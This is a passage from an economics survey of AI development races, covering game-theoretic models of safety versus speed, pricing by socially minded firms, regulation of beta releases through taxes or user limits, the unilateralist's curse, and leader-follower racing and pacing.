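| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The winner of the whole race also collects a prize of 10,000, which two developers split if they finish together. A safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish and an unsafe one about 67. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster, with probability r, and then loses everything it has earned. If r is 60%, the average payoffs per round, including the prize, are these:

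| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61 | 31 |

An unsafe developer gets a higher payoff than a safe one, whether its rival is safe or unsafe, although two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones. Developers are more likely to copy a rival the more its payoff exceeds their own. At the imitation strength Han and colleagues use, a developer has a 73% chance of copying a rival whose payoff is 10 higher. Unsafe development therefore spreads until it dominates the population, even though nobody in the model wants a disaster.

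When the prize is large, this depends on two thresholds for r, the probability that an unsafe developer loses the prize after reaching it. Unsafe developers who race each other reach the prize s times as fast as safe ones. They would all do better by being safe if s(1 − r) is below 1, or r > 1 − 1/s. Safety spreads by imitation only if it earns more than unsafe development against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires r > 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would be better off safe but end up unsafe. Below 33%, unsafe development has the higher average payoff, and the researchers argue that regulation there would be counterproductive.

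That last argument doesn't apply to catastrophes that hit the public. The payoffs include only the developers' own gains and losses, and in the basic model a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. The zones stay the same when a disaster also hits the other developers in the race, but counting bystanders' losses would shrink the range in which unsafe development is best.

A developer with a fixed disposition can't respond to a threat, but penalties still affect which dispositions spread. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, though this slows them too. If the punishment stops an unsafe rival completely, safe developers that punish take over throughout the dilemma zone,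 but it also suppresses risk-taking where it would be worthwhile. Rewards for safe developers, such as sharing knowledge or staff with them, don't have this drawback.

### When some developers have more rivals than others

In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to race every other developer. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on networks, where each races and copies only its neighbors. On a square grid, where every developer has four neighbors, almost nothing changes. On networks where a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few, unsafe conduct becomes rarer at nearly every level of risk, but the dilemma zone remains.

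This is probably because other developers copy the hubs. Once its neighbors have copied it, a safe hub earns 51 from each of them at the 60% risk above, while an unsafe hub earns 31. Hubs also add up their payoffs from all their races, so they look very successful to a neighbor in only two races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of neighbors, the benefit of the unequal network almost disappears.

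Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some hubs, the developers with many connections, always act safely, whatever the payoffs. In a very long race, where the earnings in each round matter more than the prize, making only the best-connected developer in a population of 1,000 safe usually leads all the others to act safely. This happens even when the risk is low and developers would earn more by taking chances. In a short race, more developers must be made safe, but starting with the best-connected ones still sharply reduces unsafe conduct. They conclude that regulators could concentrate on a small, influential minority.

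That may be good advice for an industry with hundreds of firms. But there are only a few leading AI companies, and nearly all of them compete with one another. This is closer to the basic model, in which the network doesn't help.

People don't seem to have fixed dispositions either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played the race in pairs for real stakes in the game's own currency, with the round payoffs in the first table above. Participants' taste for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe choices, and raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The rival's last move mattered much more. For a participant who had just played safe and was level in the race, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 or 1.9.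 Being ahead made unsafe choices less likely in that situation, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. The experiment also provides little information about w, because only the person who took a risk could lose by it and nobody had to decide how much to care about a victim. The experiment does suggest that a developer's unsafe conduct is weak evidence of its character.

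### Companies with a social mission

Leading AI companies say they pursue social benefit as well as profit. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask how a company that actually pursued both would price an AI that can replace human workers. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

The company in Lehr and Restrepo's model is a monopolist that values its profits, the welfare of households and the stability of wages. A pure profit-maximizer would follow Lerner's rule, (P − MC)/P = 1/ε, where P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit and ε measures how strongly demand falls when the price rises. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number M that depends on the company's motives. M is lower if the company cares about the total gains to society and higher if it cares about wage losses. Concern about inequality can raise or lower M, depending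 on whether the AI competes with poor or rich workers.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI does each job at half the cost of a worker. With ε = 3, a profit-maximizer eventually charges 50% above cost. A company that would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy has an M of 0.5 and charges 20% above cost. A company that cares only about profits and stable wages charges more than the profit-maximizer at first, especially for AI that replaces low-paid workers, and drops the extra charge as workers move to other jobs. They conclude that a socially minded company should pursue its social goals mainly by making AI cheaper.

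Their model leaves out catastrophic risk, and including it could reverse that advice. Lower prices increase use, and if more use makes a disaster more likely, a company that counted all the victims might charge more or hold the product back. How much a company cares about people in general doesn't determine how cautious it will be. In the accident illustration, w covers only the victims of a disaster, so a developer could have a high w and still release its AI quickly because it also cares about the people the AI would help.

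Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) argue in *The Morality of Markets* that competition doesn't weaken a company's good intentions if prices can adjust freely and the cost of ethical conduct grows in proportion to sales. Tougher competition makes ethical conduct more costly, because customers switch more readily to a cheaper or less scrupulous rival. It also shrinks profit margins, so a company gains less from each customer it wins by behaving badly. Under these conditions, the two effects cancel exactly.

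The second condition probably fails for advanced AI. Much of the cost of making a model safe comes once, before release, and is the same for a thousand customers as for a billion, so a company that loses half its market still has to pay that part in full.

Dewatripont and Tirole also find an exception when companies have to break even. If customers prefer the less ethical product, highly ethical suppliers imitate less ethical ones, and the two economists suggest shielding them from intense competition. Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, think this exception undermines the main result. Their model divides a company's moral concern by 1 + γ, where γ measures how tightly the need to break even binds. If the same discount applied to w, a developer with w = 1 and γ = 3 would act as if w were 0.25. In the accident illustration, its stake would fall from 100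 to 40.

### Should a caring developer compete?

Some people who fear advanced AI argue that careful developers should build it anyway, so that careless ones don't win. The argument needs five premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not the careful developer takes part.
2. The danger depends on who wins.
3. The careful developer would take some of the careless developers' chance of winning.
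4. Rivals would not become so much more reckless in response that the benefit disappears.
5. The careful developer would stay careful.

Suppose two careless developers would each have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if they won, and a careful one would have a 5% chance. If only the winner can cause a disaster and all three are equally likely to win, the careful developer's entry lowers the total risk from 20% to 15%.

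The claim that somebody will build it anyway is a familiar excuse, and Dewatripont and Tirole note that arms dealers and doctors who overprescribe opioids use the same reasoning. The claim may still be true of AI, given how many companies are trying to build it. But a strong entrant could cause it to be built sooner, leaving less time for safety research. If every careful developer accepts the claim and joins the race, they also help to make it true.

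The claim that the danger depends on who wins assumes the winner-only rule. If the risks are independent, adding the careful developer raises the total risk in the example from 36% to 39%. Under weakest-link risk, the total stays at 20%, and the newcomer would probably relax its own safeguards to match the others', as in Polborn's model.

Gans (2025), in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, disputes the claim that a careful developer can take the careless developers' place. (Gans and Gan are different economists.) He grants that safe artificial general intelligence is possible and that some funders will pay for it even at the expense of profit. But their organization could reduce the use of unrestricted products only by competing with for-profit firms after those products exist, which would be prohibitively expensive. It therefore doesn't stop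 the firms from developing them. This is the most serious objection to a plan that relies on selling a safer product. The objection is weaker if the first powerful AI determines the outcome, because then the careful developer only has to finish first.

How rivals would respond is less clear. In the example, the benefit of entry disappears if the two careless developers' risk rises from 20% to 27.5%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra firms push everyone toward speed, but that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower, safer pace should lead its competitors to slow down too. Consistent with this, participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's study were more likely to play safe after a rival had done so. But they also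 tended to take more risks when they were behind, so a careful developer that pulled ahead might lead its rivals to take more risks.

The premise that the careful developer would stay careful looks the weakest for an ordinary company, which has to satisfy investors and break even, and sees careless rivals doing well. If its own risk drifts from 5% to 20%, its entry has achieved nothing. A careless company can also sincerely believe that it is the careful one and join the race for the same reason.

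The argument is therefore more convincing for a developer with secure funding and a binding commitment to go slowly, as a public project might have, than for a start-up that has to stay near the front to raise money. But the slower developer would find it harder to win, and if it had no real chance of winning, it couldn't stop careless developers from winning.

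## Beliefs: developers who disagree about the danger

A developer may take too little care because it gives little weight to the victims or because it thinks a disaster is unlikely. As in the accident illustration, both can lead to the same precautions, but higher compensation makes the first kind of developer more careful, while better information makes the second more careful.

A large enough fine can still correct for a developer that underestimates the danger. If a developer sees only a share k of the true danger, a fine of F gives it an effective stake of k(F + wH). When H = 100, a fully caring developer (w = 1) that sees a fifth of the danger (k = 1/5) needs a fine of 400 to reach the planner's stake of 100. But the same fine would give a fully caring developer with accurate beliefs a stake of 500, and that developer would spend more than twice as much on precaution as a planner would.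 No fine will affect a developer that sees no danger, because its k is 0.

Eminent researchers disagree about the danger. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note that Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about the threats from AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such concerns as overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, so their disagreement is unlikely to come from ignorance of the technology. The paper also quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who thinks the risks are real but that the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model how much a developer should release before it has learned about the risks.

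### Testing before release

The model has one developer, N households and two periods. In the first period, the developer chooses how many people, m, may use its AI. Users pay what the AI is worth to them, after allowing for any harm it may do to them. Each user also adds to the harm the AI does to everyone else, and nobody knows how large that harm is. A limited release, or beta test, may reveal its size before the second period, when the developer can release the AI to everyone or withdraw it. The chance of learning the size of the harm is (m/κ)ᵅ, where κ is the number of users needed for certainty and α is between 0 and 1.

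Suppose a million people are each willing to pay 10 in each period. The harm to others is either 0 or 40 per user, and the regulator considers these equally likely. The chance of learning is √(m/500,000). The developer loses nothing from the harm itself.

The regulator estimates that each first-period user produces a benefit of 10 but costs other people 20, a net loss of 10. But a test may show that the AI is harmless, and a full release in the second period would then be worth 10 million. The AI has an even chance of being harmless, so the information is worth 5 million on average. The best test has 125,000 users. It costs 1.25 million and has a 50% chance of revealing the harm, so its expected net gain is 1.25 million.

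When both periods count equally, the general formula for the best test is

m = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ,

where Λ is the expected future gain per person divided by the current loss per tester. In the example, Λ is 5/10.

Without regulation, this developer sells to everyone in both periods, because it keeps the revenue while others bear the harm. A developer that bore enough of the harm itself would test voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example.

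### Why taxes fail when beliefs differ

A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. A regulator can collect it after the harm, based on the actual damage, or beforehand, based on the expected damage. The table shows how many people would use the AI in the first period under each policy, depending on how likely the developer thinks the AI is to be harmful. The regulator's estimate is 50%.

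| Policy | Developer's estimate: 50% | 40% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tax on realized harm | 125,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tax on the harm the regulator expects | 125,000 | 180,000 | 405,000 |
| Limit of 125,000 users | 125,000 | 125,000 | 125,000 |

If the developer agrees with the regulator that the chance of harm is 50%, a tax on realized harm leads it to make the planner's choice, because it expects to pay 20 per user, the same as the expected harm. A developer that puts the chance at 10% expects to pay only 4 per user and earn 10, so it skips the test and sells to everyone. By the regulator's estimate, society then loses 5 million on average instead of gaining 1.25 million. Even a developer that puts the chance at 40% runs a test four times too large.

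A tax on expected harm uses the regulator's estimate, so the developer pays 20 per tester whatever it believes. But its beliefs still affect how much it expects to gain from the test. A developer that is 90% sure its AI is harmless expects the test to lead to a profitable release, so it values the information at 9 per person, while the regulator values it at 5. It therefore tests on 405,000 people.

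The regulator could correct this with a surcharge equal to the extra value the optimist sees in the test. In the example, that is 4 million multiplied by the chance of learning, or 2 million for a test of the right size. A developer that agreed with the regulator would owe no surcharge, so every optimist has a reason to claim that it agrees. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the tax is impractical because it depends on beliefs the regulator can't observe.

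The regulator could instead set one rate for everyone. If half of all developers put the chance of harm at 50% and half at 10%, the best single rate is about 25 per user. At that rate, the developers who agree with the regulator that the chance is 50% test on about 55,000 people, and the optimists test on about 177,000. Both tests are the wrong size because the rate is a compromise between the two groups.

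### Testing followed by approval

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a limit on the number of users instead. The regulator permits a test on up to 125,000 people, looks at the results, and then either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI. Every developer in the table wants more users than the limit allows, so they all test on the full 125,000, which is the right number, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe.

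The policy's only assumption about the developer's beliefs is that they would lead it to release at least as much as the regulator wants. This is fairly safe to assume when most of the harm falls on other people. A developer that bears one-millionth of the harm will usually want to sell as much as it can, even if it's quite pessimistic.

A tax can achieve the same result if it takes all the developer's revenue whenever the test is the wrong size, but such a tax is effectively a limit. The comparison between taxes and limits therefore applies only to ordinary taxes, which charge the same rate for each user.

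Developers' limited ability to pay is another reason to prefer limits over a tax. If the tax can't exceed the developer's revenue, the developer in the example pays at most 10 per user, however much harm it does. Even a developer that agreed with the regulator about the danger would expect to pay only 5 per user, so it would release the AI to everyone.

The case for limits is weaker in some other respects. The regulator has to know how much a test of a given size is likely to reveal, and it judges the outcome by its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Harm in the model also grows in proportion to the number of users, so a test on an eighth of the population does an eighth of the damage of a full release. This assumption may be reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but a single user might cause a catastrophe, and a limit on users doesn't prevent an accident inside the company. If a release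 can't be undone, testing by release has no value in the model, and the regulator should allow the AI if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid it otherwise.

### When a tax is enough

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is much more favorable to taxes. In his model, scientists choose which of two versions of a technology to improve, and industries choose which one to adopt. Either version may be harmful. Gans shows that a tax equal to the expected harm leads to the best possible choices of both research and adoption when the chance of research success follows a common type of formula.

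The two results differ because everyone in Gans's model starts with the same estimate of the danger and revises it in the same way. If the estimate is 50% and half of all industries use a version without any sign of harm, everyone lowers it to 33%. The regulator and the company therefore interpret a tax based on that estimate in the same way. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that a tax is enough when beliefs agree, so the papers don't contradict each other. Assuming identical beliefs is a problem only if companies and regulators actually disagree, because it then hides the main weakness of taxes.

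Gans also compares policies when regulators can act only against a version they know to be harmful and companies can't pay more than the technology earns. Liability then does at least as well as a tax, which does at least as well as a ban on adoption, and a ban on research does worst. Suppose each improvement to a technology is worth 10 and its harm is 15. After one improvement, people are better off without it, but after two, its benefit of 20 exceeds the harm. A ban on adoption would prevent that gain, while a tax of 15 would discourage adoption only until the second improvement.

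Liability has a further advantage over a tax in this comparison because it also affects companies that adopt a version whose harm is still uncertain. They know they may have to pay later, but their response depends on how likely they think harm is. A company that thought harm was half as likely as the regulator did would respond as if the payment were half as large.

The two papers agree more about catastrophes than their main results suggest. If the harm in the example were above 20, even two improvements couldn't justify it, and Gans says that very large harms strengthen the case for bans. His assumption about learning is also less convincing for catastrophes. In his model, if every industry uses a version for one period without any sign of harm, the probability that it is harmful falls to zero. But years of safe use may be weak evidence against a disaster that requires rare circumstances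 or a more capable system.

Another argument for limits doesn't depend on what developers believe. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator that doesn't know whether the people who most want a product also do the most harm with it. If they do, a flat tax mainly turns away harmless customers. Kang finds that a regulator that wants to protect against the worst case should set a ceiling on use, although a flat tax can be best if the regulator knows whether the people who most want the product do more harm or less.

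### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement creates a different problem when any one of several developers can take a dangerous step alone, such as publishing a powerful technique. Suppose five well-meaning developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. For N developers with an independent error rate of p, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

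Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and overpay. The problem can arise even if no developer is selfish or biased. Developers can be as likely to err toward caution as toward boldness, but only the boldest estimate determines what happens.

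In the model, each developer's estimate of a release's value equals the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is either −1, so that nobody should go ahead, or +1. The table shows the chance of a release with five developers, depending on how they decide.

| How the five decide | Harmful release (−1) | Beneficial release (+1) |
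|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One appointed developer decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They act on their average estimate | 1% | 99% |

If the five developers act alone, the chance of a harmful release is 58%, but a model that gave them all the average estimate would put it at only 1%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone make themselves less likely to do so. One of the three ways they suggest to follow it is for developers to share their data and reasoning. Developers may still disagree afterward, and sharing can be dangerous if the information is what they want to keep secret.

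A developer can also correct for the curse on its own. It should ask how good the release would be if every other developer had decided against it, because its own decision matters only in that case. If good and bad releases are equally common and there are four developers, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1, rather than 0. If the release's true value is −1, this cuts the chance of a mistaken release from 50% to 9%. But the correction requires developers to know roughly how many others are in the same position, and to reason more carefully than people usually do.

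The remaining option is for developers to keep their own views of the danger but follow the decision of a group or an institution. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and participants at a 1975 conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. Approval by a regulator has the same effect within a country. Across countries, the original problem can return, because the regulator with the most favorable view is the most likely to allow the release.

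The main objection is that a lot of progress came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that the principle can do harm where people are already too reluctant to act.

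It's also unclear who should have a vote. Someone who thinks a technology is too dangerous may never acquire the ability to build it, so a vote among those who can build it favors the optimists. This seems especially relevant to AI, since people who think nobody should build advanced AI are unlikely to start companies that build it. Including everyone the decision affects would reduce the bias but be much harder to organize.

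Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem. If each of five developers had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good release to be harmful, and any of them could block it, at least one would block it 41% of the time.

The 41% figure also depends on the developers making independent errors. AI companies read much of the same research, so they may make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance of a mistaken release would be only 10%, but a majority vote wouldn't reduce it, because they would all be wrong together. Real companies' errors probably fall somewhere between independent and identical. The curse applies most directly to steps that are equally harmful whoever takes them. When each company decides whether to release its own model, one may be right to go ahead while another is wrong.

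### Racing toward a shared disaster

Developers' beliefs about one another matter as well. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, models two rivals, which he interprets as the United States and China, that must decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs I and has a probability p of causing a disaster that costs each rival D. If it goes well, the leader gets the whole prize, V, and the follower gets nothing. The expected payoffs are

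Leader: (1 − p)V − pD − I

Follower: −pD

The follower suffers the disaster too, so pD appears in both payoffs and cancels when a developer compares them. The developer will therefore want to move first whenever V is above I/(1 − p), however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose I = 10, V = 100, p = 50% and D = 300. The leader's expected payoff is −110 and the follower's is −150, so each rival prefers to lead, by a margin of 40. If D rises to 3,000, the payoffs fall to −1,460 and −1,500, but the margin is still 40. With D at 300, each rival prefers to lead whenever V is above 20, but leading has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 320. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". He contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. In that case a larger disaster does discourage an attack, because it lowers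 only the payoff from attacking.

Caring more about victims wouldn't help in this model, because a developer that counted everyone's losses would have a larger D, which would also cancel.

D cancels out only if the developer is certain that its rival will deploy if it doesn't. If it puts the chance of this at r, moving first adds (1 − r)pD to its expected losses, so D affects its decision again. In the example, the developer would move first only if it thought its rival was more than 73% likely to deploy. With a D of 3,000, that threshold would be 97%.

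Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a high enough risk of disaster keeps firms from racing forever, supports this objection. They also report that after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. Public statements are weak evidence of what companies will do, but they give some reason to doubt that rivals will always press ahead. Tan's result is therefore more convincing for a final dash, when there is no time to respond, than for a race that lasts years.

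### Developers that think they are safer

The cancellation also requires both rivals to be equally dangerous. If a developer thinks that its own risk is p₁ and its rival's is p₂, its gain from moving first is

(1 − p₁)V − I + D(p₂ − p₁).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose a developer puts its own risk at 50% and its rival's at 60%. If D is 300, the premium is 30, and the total gain from moving first rises from 40 to 70. The developer would even deploy an AI worth nothing to it, just to keep its rival from going first. If D is 3,000, the premium is 300, so the developer that fears disaster most has the strongest reason to race.

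Each rival can believe that it is the safer developer, though at most one of them can be right. A model with identical developers would miss the effect of these beliefs. If each developer puts its own risk at 50% and the other's at 60%, the average estimate for both is 55%. A model that uses this average for both developers has no premium, and it puts the gain from moving first at 35 when each developer sees a gain of 70.

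The premium can also discourage racing. A developer that puts its own risk at 60% and its rival's at 50% gains nothing by moving first if D is 300, and it strongly prefers to follow if D is 3,000. Tan's claim that the size of the disaster is irrelevant therefore holds only when developers believe they are exactly as safe as their rivals. Evidence from a neutral party about which developer is safer could slow down a developer that had overrated its own safety.

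Tan predicts that a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", wouldn't slow the race by itself and could speed it up if each developer blamed the other's poor safety. This follows if the warning only makes developers think a catastrophe would be worse. If it also made them think a catastrophe was more likely, they would see less chance of enjoying the prize. Raising p from 50% to 75% for both rivals would double the value at which moving first becomes attractive, from 20 to 40.

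### A private penalty

A penalty that only the leader pays doesn't cancel out. If the leader owes F when its AI causes a disaster, moving first is attractive only when V is above (I + pF)/(1 − p). In the example, where V is 100, a penalty of 80 is enough to remove the gain from moving first. Tan shows that a penalty of 2D, or 600 here, would raise the threshold to 620, which is the best level for the two rivals together but doesn't account for anyone else.

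Sharing the prize would also work, but the follower would need about 48% of it to reach the same threshold. As D grows, the required share approaches half.

This penalty, like any imposed after the fact, would be useless if the courts didn't survive, and no developer could pay twice the cost of global ruin. Tan acknowledges both problems and suggests that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. He also argues that a smaller deposit would still help. But his formula multiplies the penalty by the chance of disaster, which fits a payment for actual harm better than a deposit lost for lacking a certificate. A developer that deployed without a certificate would certainly lose its deposit, so in the example a deposit of 40 would be as effective as a penalty of 80 for causing a disaster.

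The difference is larger for an overconfident developer. If it puts its own risk at 10% and its rival's at 50%, its gain from moving first is 200. It expects to pay a penalty for disaster only one time in ten, so the penalty would have to be 2,000 to offset that gain. A deposit that it was certain to lose would have to be 200. That is five times the deposit needed for a developer that thinks both are equally risky, because the overconfident developer would still believe its rival is more dangerous. A regulator that could block any deployment that lacked a certificate wouldn't have to work out the right amount for either developer.

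## Capability: leaders, followers and what they know of each other

Two developers with the same aims and the same estimate of the danger can still take different amounts of care because one is ahead of the other. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team that will probably lose has little reason to be careful, because its precautions matter only if it wins. The leader can slow down a little and stay in front, but it will do so only if it knows it is ahead.

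### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues study two states in a version of Armstrong and colleagues' race. Each state again has a random capability and gives up some of it for safety, which leaves it with a score, k. But the higher score no longer always wins. State i's chance of beating state j is

e^(mkᵢ)/(e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is random. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time when m is 5 and 88% of the time when m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

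The table shows the model's chance of disaster for two developers at three gaps in capability. Each developer knows both capabilities and has an enmity of 1, so it cares only about its own success.

| Decisiveness (m) | No gap | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 47% | 17% |
| 20 | 90% | 59% | 14% |
| No luck | 100% | 50% | 0% |

When m is 5 and there is no gap, both developers choose a safety level of 0.4. Cutting safety by another percentage point would raise a developer's chance of winning by 1.25 points. Since a win is worth only 0.4 to the developer, it would gain half a point. It would lose the same amount from having a more dangerous AI in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. When m is 20, the same cut raises the chance of winning by five points, so both developers lower safety to 0.1, where the gain and loss are again equal.

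Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that more decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous. The last column of the table shows an exception when the gap between leader and follower is large. Luck then gives the follower some hope of winning with a dangerous AI, so removing luck makes the race safer.

When developers learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are level cut their precautions. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m), the degree to which scores rather than luck determine the winner. A small cut in safety changes the chance of winning most when the scores are equal. Luck weakens that effect, so it increases caution most among level developers. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. At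 that value, a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of races and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%.

This partly overturns the earlier finding that information increases risk. Telling developers about their rivals' capability can reduce the risk, especially early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure what will work. Developers that know only their own capability are still never safer than developers that know no one's.

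Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War races. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. Openness might have slowed that race. But the public launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 sped up competition, because it showed the Americans that they were close behind. These cases don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit it, and the number of missiles a country builds is weak evidence of how carefully it builds them.

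The results also depend on the winner-only rule. If the loser's precautions count for half of total safety, each state gets less benefit from its own precautions. With an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each state then chooses half as much safety as before.

### When a follower gambles

A follower may be tempted to deploy a technology it does not yet understand. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits long enough learns to deploy the technology without risk, but its rival may win first.

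A simplified example shows how a developer's position affects its choice between deploying now and waiting. Suppose that deploying now has a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise leaves the developer's chances as they were. Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 and losing is worth −e, where e is enmity. A follower that is certain to lose if it waits gets −e by waiting and −0.1 − 0.7e by deploying, so it deploys if e is above one-third. If it had caught up and could expect to win half the time by waiting, it would deploy only if e were above two-thirds, so an enmity of 0.5 would lead it to deploy when behind but not when level.

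In the full model, a follower that catches up has another reason to be careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* explains that this is true only if enmity is high and the follower has a real chance of winning. If deploying early had a 2% chance of winning instead of 20%, a follower in the simplified example would do it only at an enmity above 0.83. The most dangerous follower is one that is behind but could still win. The leader may then deploy early as well, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

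Outsiders could therefore sometimes reduce the risk by helping either the follower catch up or the leader pull away. Stafford and colleagues are rightly wary of this advice, because helping a hopeless follower catch up part of the way could make it dangerous, and an outsider would have to know both sides' capabilities quite precisely to avoid that. Lowering enmity is safer, because it never raises the risk in their model.

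Making each attempt safer can raise the overall risk of disaster. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, both can hold back while one is behind. Cutting the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would make a disaster more likely, because the states would start using a technology they had been avoiding. A larger improvement could still make the race safer.

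### Racing and pacing

In these models, developers can't agree to slow down and then check on each other. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can respond to each other's speed. The firms have the same preferences but different positions in the race. The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability, and the safety threshold is the highest capability that current safety knowledge can handle. A disaster is possible only when the frontier is above the threshold.

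A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind also develops at full speed, and only the leader holds back. The leader may pause, giving up its lead, until the two firms can advance together at a safe pace.

The three regions of risk come from weighing profit growth against danger. In the earlier example, a firm's profit grows at rate 2 with its own capability and shrinks at rate 1 with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed.

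- If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by 0.5. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, that growth is worth the danger, and the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- If the rival is going to race anyway, a firm that also races gains 1 in growth. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, each firm therefore races if it expects the other to race, although both would be better off pacing.
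- When the hazard is above 1, even a firm whose rival never slows down gains by pausing for a while, so all-out racing can't last.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle region, and the leader is at the safety threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured against its current profit. Slowing down is worth 0.370 if the rival catches up and then joins it at a safe pace, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do.

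A leader that starts too far above the threshold will race forever even under the pacing strategy, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety knowledge to catch up. This makes an early agreement more valuable than a late one. The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that both firms know exactly where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about the danger, so a firm that thinks it is pacing could look to its rival as if it were racing.

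### Hidden progress

AI companies can have more capable models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag between development and deployment, during which a rival can't see the new model. A firm that secretly abandons a safe pace can therefore race for the whole lag before its rival responds. By then it has a lasting lead, so the threat of an all-out race deters it less.

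If the hazard is a constant 0.75 whenever the frontier is above the threshold, and the other numbers stay the same, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm. Breaking the pace is worth 0.36 if the rival notices immediately and 0.44 if it never notices. The firms can sustain a safe pace only if the lag before the rival notices is shorter than the time a racing firm needs to raise its own profit by about 70%. With a hazard of 0.55, the limit falls to the time needed for a 9% rise, because the firms have less to fear from a race. Outside the middle region, the lag does not affect whether pacing is possible.

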